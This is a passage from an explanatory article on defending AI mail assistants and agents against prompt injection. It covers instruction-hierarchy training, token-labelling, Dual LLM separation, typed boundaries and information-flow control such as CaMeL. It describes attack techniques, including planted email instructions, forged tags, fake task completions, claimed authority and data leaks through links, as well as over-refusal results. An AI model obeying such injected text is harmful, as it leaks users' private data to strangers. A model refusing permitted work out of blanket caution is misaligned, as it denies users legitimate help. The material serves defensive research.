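4. The email's order would require a response that sends the budget to the stranger. None is left, so the order drops out, and the assistant just writes the summary.

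This outcome depends on the developer's rule. Without it, the responses left after step 3 include some that both summarise the mail and send the budget. The set at step 4 is therefore not empty, and the steps, read literally, keep the stranger's order as a compatible extra task. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by counting unrelated instructions as unsuitable even if they contradict nothing. A developer can also avoid it by telling the assistant to take no action that the user has not requested.

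Another oddity is that the formula treats all of a role's requests as a block. If a user asks for a summary and also for something the developer forbids, then under the formula the model discards both requests. In the more sensible explanation that Guo and colleagues give beside the formula, the model ignores only the conflicting instructions.

### Training on fresh conflicts

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the ones that score well more likely. OpenAI describes several ways this can go wrong. A model may fail a test because the instructions are too complicated, even though it ranks them correctly. A second model that scores the responses can make mistakes, which the model in training may learn to exploit. The model can also learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious, which is safe but makes it useless.

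IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks designed to avoid these problems. Each task has a simple high-ranked instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi", to answer in a particular data format, or never to reveal a certain PIN. A lower-ranked message then tries to make the model break that instruction. A short Python program checks only whether the response follows the high-ranked instruction, so the check doesn't depend on what the attacker wrote.

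The tasks also vary so that no single trick works on all of them. Some combine two to six constraints, and others require the model to find an item in a message and report it in a strict format. To penalise over-refusal, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that an attacking model had rewritten to look forbidden. In one task, the high-ranked message contains a password and a note that it is not confidential. A model that has learned to refuse whenever a password appears fails this task.

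Guo and colleagues generated the conflicting messages during training, using an attacking model without safety guardrails. This model wrote a message, received feedback on whether it had worked on the current version of GPT-5-Mini (a small OpenAI model from 2025), and revised it within a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then answered the final message several times, and the Python program scored the answers. The attacking model never changed, but its messages became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved, because it always tested them against the latest version. Guo and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary writing and tool-use tasks to preserve GPT-5-Mini's other abilities. They call the resulting model GPT-5-Mini-R.

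| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against adaptive human attackers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
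| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The internal prompt injection test is the closest to the budget email, because its attacks try to make an agent take actions such as sending malicious emails. GPT-5-Mini-R resisted all of them, although the IH-Challenge tasks involve things like passwords and word choice. This suggests the model learned something general about rank, though the test was static. The gain on CyberSecEval 2 was small, and the score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86.

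For the adaptive human test, OpenAI hired 127 people and let them revise their attacks. It offered a $510 bounty for most combinations of model and task type, shared among those who succeeded. The attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini-R, compared with 33 against the original model. Only 0.4% of attempts against GPT-5-Mini-R worked, but the attackers eventually succeeded on nearly 12% of tasks. The tasks were of the same types as those in the training data, which probably helped the model.

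The training lowered the model's chat win rate and user preference score, but not its scores on science and mathematics questions. Guo and colleagues call both declines slight. The declines still matter commercially, because a company has to decide whether better resistance to rare attacks is worth a model that people like a little less in every conversation.

Guo and colleagues also repeated the training without the tasks that penalise over-refusal. Average robustness rose further, to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations was 0.613, compared with 0.773 for the model trained on all the tasks. Comparing the two models on robustness alone would therefore favour the one that refuses too much.

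### Marking data as data

An instruction hierarchy works only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from. Most models get this information from the tags that open and close each message. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out two weaknesses of these tags. Only a few tokens carry the information, so its influence may fade over a long document, and attackers who learn the tags can imitate them. A forged tag can do a lot of damage in a model trained to respect rank, because the model gives more weight to whatever appears under a privileged tag. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement.

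The simplest remedies change only the prompt. In 2024, Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting, which in its most basic form puts special delimiters around the untrusted text to help the model tell it apart from instructions. Guo and colleagues credit the same work with the "sandwich" defence, which repeats the trusted instruction after the untrusted text. In their tests, the sandwich made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. For GPT-5-Mini-R, small gains in robustness from such additions came with larger losses in capability, and some additions reduced both.

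*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines markers with training. It reserves certain tokens to separate the developer's instruction from the data. Ordinary code, called the front end, deletes anything in the data that would turn into one of these tokens. The front end repeats this until nothing is left to remove, since deleting one marker could join the text on either side into another. An attacker therefore can't forge the real markers, but can still write something similar.

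They then train the model to use the markers. At least half the training examples are normal. In the others, the data contains an extra instruction taken from elsewhere in the training set, and the correct response ignores it. Some of these examples also contain a fake answer to the original task, because attackers often pretend that the original task is finished and a new one has begun.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two open models, Llama and Mistral, with injections that tried to make the model print a particular word. Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against the defended models. When a second language model wrote and refined the injection, StruQ reduced the success rate on Llama from 97% to 9%. When an automated optimiser could use the model's internal numbers, StruQ reduced the rate only from 97% to 58%. The defence had almost no effect on the quality of ordinary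 answers.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, argues that StruQ's training objective is incomplete. It raises the probability of the right response but doesn't directly lower the probability of the response the attacker wants. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, so making one more likely may do little to suppress another.

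SecAlign therefore gives the model pairs of responses to the same injected input. Let x be the input, y₁ the response to the real instruction and y₂ the response to the injected one. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ the probability from a frozen copy made before this training. The model is trained to minimise:

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ] )

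Here σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The quantity falls when y₁ becomes more likely, or y₂ less likely, relative to the frozen copy. This method, direct preference optimisation, is a common way to train models on human preferences. SecAlign needs no human judges because the injected instruction comes from another training example whose correct answer is already known.

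In the paper's comparison, StruQ reduced the average log probability of the attacker's response to about −140, and SecAlign reduced it to about −300. The strongest optimised attacks, which were unlike any in the training data, succeeded 27% and 45% of the time against two models trained with StruQ, but only 1% and 8% of the time against the same models trained with SecAlign. However, the test again used short texts and a fixed word to print, not an agent with a mailbox. Researchers have since built adaptive attacks designed to defeat defences of this kind.

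### Labelling every token

StruQ and SecAlign mark only the boundaries between instructions and data, while other methods label every token. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The word "send" normally has the same embedding in a user's request and in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the word's source from the surrounding text.

Wu and colleagues add a second list of numbers to each token's embedding. The model learns four such lists during training, one each for tokens from the system, the user, outside data and the model itself. Every word of a long email is then marked with its origin, however far it is from the nearest tag. On a test of indirect injection, this raised the average share of attacks that the model resisted by up to 15.75 percentage points.

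Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead rotate the embeddings of data tokens. They divide the numbers in each embedding into pairs and turn each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The rotation is fixed and adds no learned parameters, but the model still needs some ordinary training to adapt to it. They left attacks out of that training to test the rotation by itself.

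Zverev and colleagues tested the rotation by placing an unrelated instruction sometimes among the instructions and sometimes in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only in the first case. The rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Added embeddings like those of Wu and colleagues did hardly better than plain delimiters in these tests, which is hard to reconcile with that group's own results. Zverev and colleagues found that, in the model's deeper layers, the added embeddings separate instructions from data less well than a rotation does. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) instead puts the signal directly into the intermediate layers.

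All of these methods need software that can identify which text is data. This is easy for a mail assistant, because the contents of emails are always data, but harder for a general chatbot, whose users paste in text from elsewhere. Treating data purely as data can also prevent an assistant from helping when a user asks it to do what a colleague's email requests. An instruction hierarchy can let the assistant follow the email's instructions in this case, because they are consistent with the user's.

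### More ranks, and steering without training

Commercial systems can have more than four sources of instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) uses five ranks: platform rules, the developer's prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool results. Any two of these can conflict, and the paper's test covers all ten pairs.

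One extension of the kind of training used in SecAlign requires a larger margin between the right and the wrong response when a violation is more serious. If ranks run from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom, the margin for an instruction of rank j overriding one of rank i is proportional to (j − i) × (4 − i). A tool result that overrides a platform rule gets a margin of 16 units, but one that overrides the user gets only 1. An email that hijacks a user's request therefore gets the smallest margin, although it is the usual case of indirect injection.

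Averaged over the ten pairs of ranks, the share of conflicts the model resolved correctly rose from 24.5% to 83.8%. It was 97.5% for the ranks furthest apart but 71.9% for neighbouring ranks, such as the user and tool results. The model wrongly refused 5.7% of harmless requests, compared with 12.0% after standard preference training. In a related version of the model, removing the labels on individual tokens increased wrongful refusals from 2.4% to 57.6%. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that without the labels the model can detect that text has been marked off but not which rank it belongs to, so it refuses as a precaution. They tested only one fairly small model, and did not test adaptive attacks or agents taking real actions.

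Developers can also enforce a ranking without further training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes V-Steer, a method that intervenes while the model is processing a prompt. Language models have many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. V-Steer finds the heads through which a low-ranked instruction influences the next token more than the high-ranked one does. In those heads, it multiplies the contribution of the high-ranked text by 3.5 and that of the low-ranked text by 0.25.

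When a system message and a user message conflicted in simple ways, three open models followed the system message less than 18% of the time. V-Steer raised this to between 70% and 92%. When the models were told more emphatically to obey the system message, they did so at most 32% of the time, and the emphasis hardly changed which attention heads favoured the user. V-Steer requires the conflicting pieces of text to be identified. A simpler version, which boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, reduced one model's score on a general knowledge test from 66.1 to 57.6. Weaker suppression lowered the score by only 1.9 points but was less effective.

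Zeng and colleagues also tested conflicts between two instructions in the user's message, which the hierarchy ranks equally. One instruction supposedly came from a more senior person, such as a chief executive instead of an intern. Without steering, the same models followed the senior person's instruction between 34% and 61% of the time. A claim of authority in the text, which anyone writing an email can make, influenced them more than the real authority of the system message.

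### Conflicts, facts and guarantees

An instruction hierarchy resolves explicit conflicts between instructions, but the original budget email does not explicitly conflict with anything. The stranger writes that the assistant is already authorised to send the budget in reply. This is a statement of fact that does not rule out any response, so it has no effect at the formal rule's tool rank.

An email can affect how the model applies higher-ranked instructions. Suppose the developer's rule is that the assistant may answer requests for documents from people the user has authorised. To apply this rule, the model has to determine who those people are. If it accepts a stranger's emailed claim to be one of them, the stranger's request for the budget will seem to comply with the rule and every other higher-ranked instruction. The model can then rank every instruction correctly and still send the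 budget.

IH-Challenge may not prepare a model well for rules that depend on facts in lower-ranked messages. Many of its rules are unconditional, such as never revealing a PIN, so nothing in the lower-ranked message can change the right answer. This is partly why a short program can grade the tasks. Rules for real assistants often depend on facts, and those facts often arrive by email.

One could extend the hierarchy so that only the user or a higher rank can grant permission. This would stop the budget email, but the assistant would also have to refuse an auditor whom the user had authorised by phone, or check with the user first. The change wouldn't help with false facts that have nothing to do with permission. If a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, the agent has to take the account number from the invoice. A forged number doesn't contradict any instruction, and an agent that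 refused to believe anything in its mail couldn't pay any bills.

Even when instructions openly conflict, training makes a model more likely to follow the higher-ranked source but doesn't guarantee it. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of GPT-5-Mini-R, and the attacker's success rate rose during training. The main finding of *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a study of attacks that try to extract hidden information, is stated in its title. Bolliger and Jäger advise against using their method as the only protection against motivated attackers. Ordinary code can label every token of an email correctly every time, but the model has to learn how to treat the label, and an attacker can keep looking for text that makes it behave differently.

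## How does separating the model that reads from the model that acts stop an injection?

Training cannot guarantee that a model will ignore malicious instructions in a stranger's email. Developers can instead assume that any model that reads the email may follow such instructions, and give that model no way to send anything. A second model, which never reads the email, decides what to do.

Separating the model that reads from the model that acts is a form of privilege separation, which divides a system so that the part exposed to attackers cannot take consequential actions. The idea dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles including least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the permissions it needs for its job.

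Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied privilege separation to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Programs like this need special privileges for some of their work, so a programming error could let an attacker take over the whole machine. Privilege separation moved much of OpenSSH's code into a part without those privileges, so an error there no longer gives them to an attacker. This limited the damage from known flaws in earlier versions, including some discovered only after the separation was made, because it doesn't depend on recognising the flaw.

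### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the same division for language models. A planner model sees only the user's request and chooses the tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the Controller, runs the tool calls and passes results between the two models as named variables, so the planner sees the names but never the contents.

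Suppose the user asks the mail assistant for a summary of this morning's twelve messages, which include the stranger's budget email.

1. The Controller gives the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner produces a tool call to fetch the messages and store them as VAR1.
3. The Controller fetches and stores the twelve emails. It tells the planner only that VAR1 is ready.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise VAR1.
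5. The Controller replaces the name VAR1 with the full text of the emails and runs the quarantined model. It stores the resulting summary as VAR2.
6. The planner tells the Controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The stranger's claim reaches only the quarantined model. It may even lead that model to write a request to send the budget, but the Controller stores the model's output as text. The planner chooses tool calls based only on the user's request, so the email cannot add one, just as a visitor's name cannot change a parameterised query.

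An attacker can still influence the summary that the user reads. Willison warns that it might persuade the user to copy private data and paste it into the attacker's website. It might also contain a link or image that leaks data through its address, as in EchoLeak. The quarantined model in the example reads all twelve emails, so the stranger's text could make it put details from the other eleven into such an address. Willison therefore recommends allowing links and images only from approved sites.

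Willison calls the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection also fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner. Willison was particularly worried about chaining, in which one model's output becomes another's prompt.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows how an injection can succeed even when every agent has a separate planner. In its example, one agent reads a database of job applicants, another sends notifications, and a third coordinates them. The user asks for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database passes through the database agent and the coordinator as a variable that neither agent's planner reads. The coordinator then includes the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats the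 whole request as coming from its user. That planner adds a tool call that emails the applicants' data to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to groups of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without separation and 0.2% of the time when each agent separated the model that reads from the model that acts. None succeeded when agents also sent untrusted values to each other through a separate channel.

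### What may cross the boundary

A planner that never sees a message's contents can have the message summarised, but it can't decide what to do based on what the message says. Willison allowed one exception, which is that the quarantined model may choose from a fixed list of categories if ordinary code checks that its answer is on the list.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, extended this exception to four types of data: true-or-false values, choices from a list, whole numbers and decimal numbers. Free text can pass only as a variable that the planner doesn't read. For the mail assistant, the difference looks like this:

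| What may cross | Example question about an email | What a deceived quarantined model can do |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | Does the sender want a reply? | Give the wrong answer |
| Choice from a list | Is this an invoice, a meeting request or something else? | Choose the wrong category |
| Date, as a choice from a calendar | When does the sender want to meet? | Choose the wrong day |
| Number | How much is the invoice for? | Give the wrong amount |
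| Free text | What does the sender want? | Write new instructions for the planner |

Narrow types are safer because they leave the attacker fewer possible messages. In one of Jacob and colleagues' tests, the quarantined model chose meeting times from 63 hourly slots, nine a day for a week. A developer can check that all 63 are harmless for the planner to read, but couldn't check every possible 100-character message, since lower-case letters and spaces alone allow about 10¹⁴³ of them. A numeric type also allows too many values to check, but a single number doesn't read as an instruction. A long list of numbers could spell out a sentence in code, so Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists.

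In the same test, an assistant exchanged emails with another person to arrange a meeting. The quarantined model read the emails and returned a list of proposed times. The planner compared the list with the user's calendar, and a third model, which had not read the other person's emails, wrote the reply. When the other person tried to get the assistant to reveal the calendar, an ordinary agent leaked private details in 63% of exchanges and the separated agent in none. In exchanges without an attack, the ordinary agent arranged a suitable meeting 90% of the time and the separated one 91%.

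The choice of question matters as much as the type of answer. Suppose the mail assistant sorts each message into routine mail, a meeting request or a document request, and lists the document requests for the user. The stranger can get the budget email into any of the three categories, but none of them makes the assistant send the budget. Now suppose the developer adds a true-or-false question, "Is the sender authorised to have this document?", and lets the planner send the document if the answer is true. The quarantined model can base its answer only on what the stranger wrote. If it answers "true", the planner sends the budget, even though the model was restricted to answering true or false.

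### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists the Dual LLM pattern as one of six ways of building agents. In all six, once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with the current kind of language model, so each pattern gives up some generality.

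| Pattern | What it permits | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a request into one of a few prepared actions and never sees the results | The agent can do only what the developer has prepared |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content | The plan cannot adapt, and an injection can still alter what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
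| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines with the rest | The task must divide into independent pieces, and a document can still misrepresent itself |
| Dual LLM | The planner can have untrusted text processed and pass on the result without reading it | The planner cannot reason about the text, and the result may be false |
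| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The program must provide for every case in advance, and an injection can still alter the text it handles |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The answer cannot take account of the prompt's wording |

The last pattern defends against injections in the user's own input, which the user may have written deliberately or pasted in from elsewhere. The other five mainly restrict what third-party content can do.

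The restrictions differ a good deal in practice. Suppose a user tells the mail assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. With plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. Malicious text in a calendar entry cannot add a second email or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message the boss receives. A fixed plan also protects less when its tools can do many things. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a file assistant commits only to finding and moving files, but an injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

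Map-reduce limits the damage further when the task suits it. Suppose the assistant has to email this month's invoices to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could be wrongly sent to accounts, but the attacker could have achieved that with a real invoice. The file can't affect how the assistant treats the others.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect separation to make a mail assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. They based this judgement on working through designs on paper and did not measure the effect.

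### False values

The quarantined model can still return something false, and the planner's tool calls may then carry out the attack. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of a mail assistant, one user request is to answer an email with whatever information its sender wants, based on the user's recent mail. If the email comes from the stranger, the planner correctly arranges a search, a draft and a reply. The quarantined model writes the draft from the stranger's email and the search results. If those results include the budget, the stranger's text can make the model include it in the reply. The attack needs no extra tool call, because the user asked for a reply to this person.

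*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a small version of this case with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In this version, the plan is to read the user's private notes and an outsider's email, ask the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and send it. Without an injection, the quarantined model would base the reply only on the email. Dongol proves that an injection can make the reply reveal the notes, even though the injection cannot add a tool call.

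Checking the draft may not help, because the quarantined model could encode the secrets in invisible characters, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out. A developer can avoid the problem by never giving the quarantined model private data along with a stranger's text, but then it can't write replies that need both. Willison acknowledged a flaw in the Dual LLM pattern in April 2025, when he welcomed a design called CaMeL. CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks where it may go.

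Restricting the types prevents this leak but not false values, because a forged account number on an invoice is still a valid number. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their definition of prompt injection, so their attack success rates of zero do not cover it. In their test with an online shop, the quarantined model gives each customer review a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product, and another for relevance. The planner sees only the median scores, so one dishonest review among many has little effect, but an attacker who can post most of the reviews can still choose the score. The planner also reads the rest of the product page directly, so the design protects against injections in reviews but not against one that a seller puts in the description.

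### The OpenClaw experiment

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) measured how much separation contributes compared with restricting the format of messages. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools. Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which contestants tried to make a simulated mail assistant send unauthorised emails.

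The contestants had made 461,640 attempts against older models. Cheng and Tsao filtered these and removed duplicates, which left 22,899 attacks that had worked in the first phase of the challenge. They tried these attacks on a single OpenClaw agent running gpt-5-mini with no added defence, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded. They used only those 649 to compare defences.

In the separated version, a reading agent could store a summary but not send email. An acting agent could send email but received only the summary. The structured version of the summary had fixed fields for the sender, subject, main content and action items.

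| Setup | Successful attacks, of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured summary | 0 | 0% |

Without separation, the structured summary did worst in the scenario where the attacker wanted budget figures, with 49 of 173 attacks succeeding. A single agent that writes a structured summary has still read the attack and can still send email.

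The defence is only partly structural, although Cheng and Tsao call it structural. The reading agent has no tool for sending mail, and no injected text can give it one. But the acting agent does have that tool, and the summaries it receives include free text in the fields for content and action items. In the full setup, injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries. The code that checked for suspicious summaries only recorded them and let them all through. The acting agent therefore received a great deal of injected content but did not act on it. That result depended on how the model responded to a shortened, rearranged version of the attack, and another attack might survive summarising better.

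Cheng and Tsao tested the separated agents only on the 649 attacks that had beaten the single undefended agent, so the 100% success rate against that agent is a result of the selection. The rate against it on the full set was 2.83%. Rates on the selected attacks are therefore not comparable with rates from other studies. Converted to the full set, the rate for the two agents with free-form summaries is 0.009%. This conversion assumes that the other 22,250 attacks would fail against the separated agents because they failed against the single one, but Cheng and Tsao did not test this. Some of the 649 may also have succeeded by luck, since a model's behaviour varies between runs. Those attacks might fail on a second try even without a defence, and the paper does not report a second undefended run.

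A fixed set like this is much better for comparing defences, because each faces the same attacks. The drop from 92 successes to two is too large to be chance, so it is good evidence that separation did more than formatting, but the difference between two and none could easily be chance. Even for attacks drawn from the same pool, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.5% given no successes in 649 attempts.

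The contestants had also written their attacks for a single agent, so none was designed to survive being summarised and then influence a second agent. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks. They also did not report utility, so the experiment does not show whether the separated assistant did its legitimate work as well as the single one.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

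Separation works poorly for tasks in which the planner must read untrusted content to choose the next step. An agent that fixes software bugs, for example, usually starts from a bug report that anyone can file, and the planner cannot work out a fix without reading it.

Jacob and colleagues tried to convey the useful part of the bug report using only their permitted types. The quarantined model chose the kind of bug from a list and identified suspicious code by file number and line number. Another model, which had not read the report, explored the code and wrote three possible plans. A judge that had read the report then returned only the number of the best plan. With GPT-5.2, the separated agent fixed 45.0% of the bugs, compared with 68.3% for an ordinary agent. None of the test injections succeeded against the separated agent, whereas 98.9% succeeded against the ordinary one. The format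 took considerable trial and error to design and would be useless for answering email.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026), from an overlapping team, lets a little free text through instead. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted content, and a Safe Agent takes the actions. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test. The Explore Agent can see everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so the hint only has to supply what is missing for the next step, not summarise the whole bug report.

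| Test and model | Design | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Separation with no messages to the planner | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary agent | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

In the bug-fixing test, Twin Agent recovered all the utility lost to strict separation. The comparison with CaMeL is slightly unfair because, to save computation, Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten. They put CaMeL's utility with ten attempts at about 35%. Twin Agent's average on AgentDojo also includes a large loss in the Slack workplace, where utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. On a third benchmark, 3.3% of attacks still succeeded.

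The attacks in the table were static. Hu and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on bug fixing, in which the attacker wrote hints for the Safe Agent and manipulated the Explore Agent into passing them on. In single-step tests, the Explore Agent passed on the attacker's hint every time, but the Safe Agent never carried out the harmful action. Over whole tasks, with many steps and many hints, the Safe Agent carried it out in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). Hu and colleagues reran those 11 cases five times each, and the attack never succeeded again. They attributed the original failures to chance, but an attacker who can file bug reports repeatedly may still eventually succeed.

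Longer hints improved utility but also helped attackers. Hu and colleagues tested limits between 50 and 200 characters, though they measured utility on only 20 bugs. At the shorter limits, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent.

Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee of security. It assumes that an injection short enough to fit in a hint will not both persuade a strong model and get past a detector that checks each hint. Unlike strict separation, it therefore depends partly on recognising attacks. The assumption is more plausible for the actions in the bug-fixing test, such as deleting a file, than for the budget email. A claim that the sender is already authorised to receive the draft budget fits easily into 100 characters, and it looks like the kind of background information a hint is supposed to provide.

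Wang and colleagues built the benchmark AgentPI from five kinds of task in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Earlier benchmarks had largely left out such tasks. They tested eight defences, from text filters to monitors on the agent's actions, and none combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Defences that controlled the agent's actions could enforce strict limits, but often cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

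## How can a system track where each piece of data came from?

Preventing the planner from reading the mail stops a stranger's email from adding a tool call, but the email can still change the values that go into a call. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the draft budget to the company's auditor, whose address is somewhere in this morning's messages. The planner correctly plans one search and one email, but the quarantined model extracts an address that the stranger supplied, so the assistant sends the budget to the wrong recipient.

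To prevent this, the software has to know that the address came from a stranger's message, which the address itself does not reveal. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) prove in *Conflux* that no fixed rule can solve this problem by looking only at the words the model reads. If a colleague with permission for an action and an attacker without it write identical documents, the rule must treat both alike, so it either allows the attacker's action or refuses the colleague's. To tell them apart, the system needs a record, kept outside the model, of who wrote each document.

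Information-flow control is the established method for tracking where data came from. Each piece of data has a provenance label, which records its source and who may see it. Software works out the label of everything derived from that data. Before each tool call, ordinary code outside the model runs a policy check, comparing the labels with fixed rules to allow or refuse the call.

### Denning's lattice and Biba's rules

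Dorothy Denning set out the arithmetic of labels in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice here is an ordering of labels from less to more restrictive. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If the software computes a value z from x and y, then:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

A result is therefore never less restricted than anything that went into it.

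*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents with a two-part label. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the join is U if any input is U. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data, and the join is the overlap of the sets. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that combines them. An integrity label can also list everyone who might have written the data. The join is then the union of the lists, because any of those people could have influenced the result.

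Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) provides rules for handling untrusted data, which Narisetty and colleagues restate for AI agents. An agent that reads low-integrity data drops to that integrity level, and an agent at a low level may not authorise an action that requires a high one. Both rules are necessary, because the first only records the contamination and the second stops it from having an effect. Neither requires anyone to judge whether the data contains an attack.

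### The budget email, worked through

Suppose the mail assistant has read the user's request, the draft budget and the stranger's email. The company lets the user and the finance director read the budget. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted and public, and an email as readable by its sender and recipients.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | T | anyone |
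| Draft budget | T | user, finance director |
| Stranger's email | U | user, stranger |
| Anything the model writes after reading all three | U | user |

The last row follows from the joins:

T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U

anyone ∩ {user, finance director} ∩ {user, stranger} = {user}

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents two policies as sufficient for most practical cases. "Trusted action" permits a call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. "Permitted flow" permits a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data. Calls to tools that send data must satisfy one of the two. A reply that sends the budget to the stranger fails both, because the context is untrusted and only the user may read the budget. The software therefore refuses the call, regardless of how plausible the email was.

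Requiring only one of the two conditions lets users override the reader lists. If the user types an instruction to send the budget to an outside auditor, and the assistant has read nothing untrusted, the call goes through because the system assumes the user meant it. Costa and colleagues point out that permitted flow alone would limit the effect of an injection but not prevent it, because an injected email could still make the assistant send an unwanted message to someone who is allowed to read the message.

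The same calculation blocks harmless requests. If the user had asked the assistant to send the finance director a summary of the budget, and the assistant wrote it after reading the stranger's email, the summary would also have the label (U, {user}) and the call would fail, because one untrusted email restricts everything the agent does afterwards. Costa and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, without any attacks. When the agent read everything into a single context, policy checks reduced the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

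### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids much of this loss by combining the Dual LLM pattern with a separate label on every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. With the request to send the budget to the auditor, they would work like this:

1. The planner model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the messages, has the quarantined model extract the auditor's address, opens the budget and sends it to that address.
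2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the messages and attaches two records to them, "Sources" for where they came from and "Readers" for who may see them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which must answer in the format the program specifies, here an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address as a variable. The address inherits the labels of the messages, so it counts as untrusted.
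5. The interpreter opens the budget, which has its own list of readers.
6. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. The policy is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Here the recipient came from an untrusted source and is not one of the budget's readers, so the policy denies the call.

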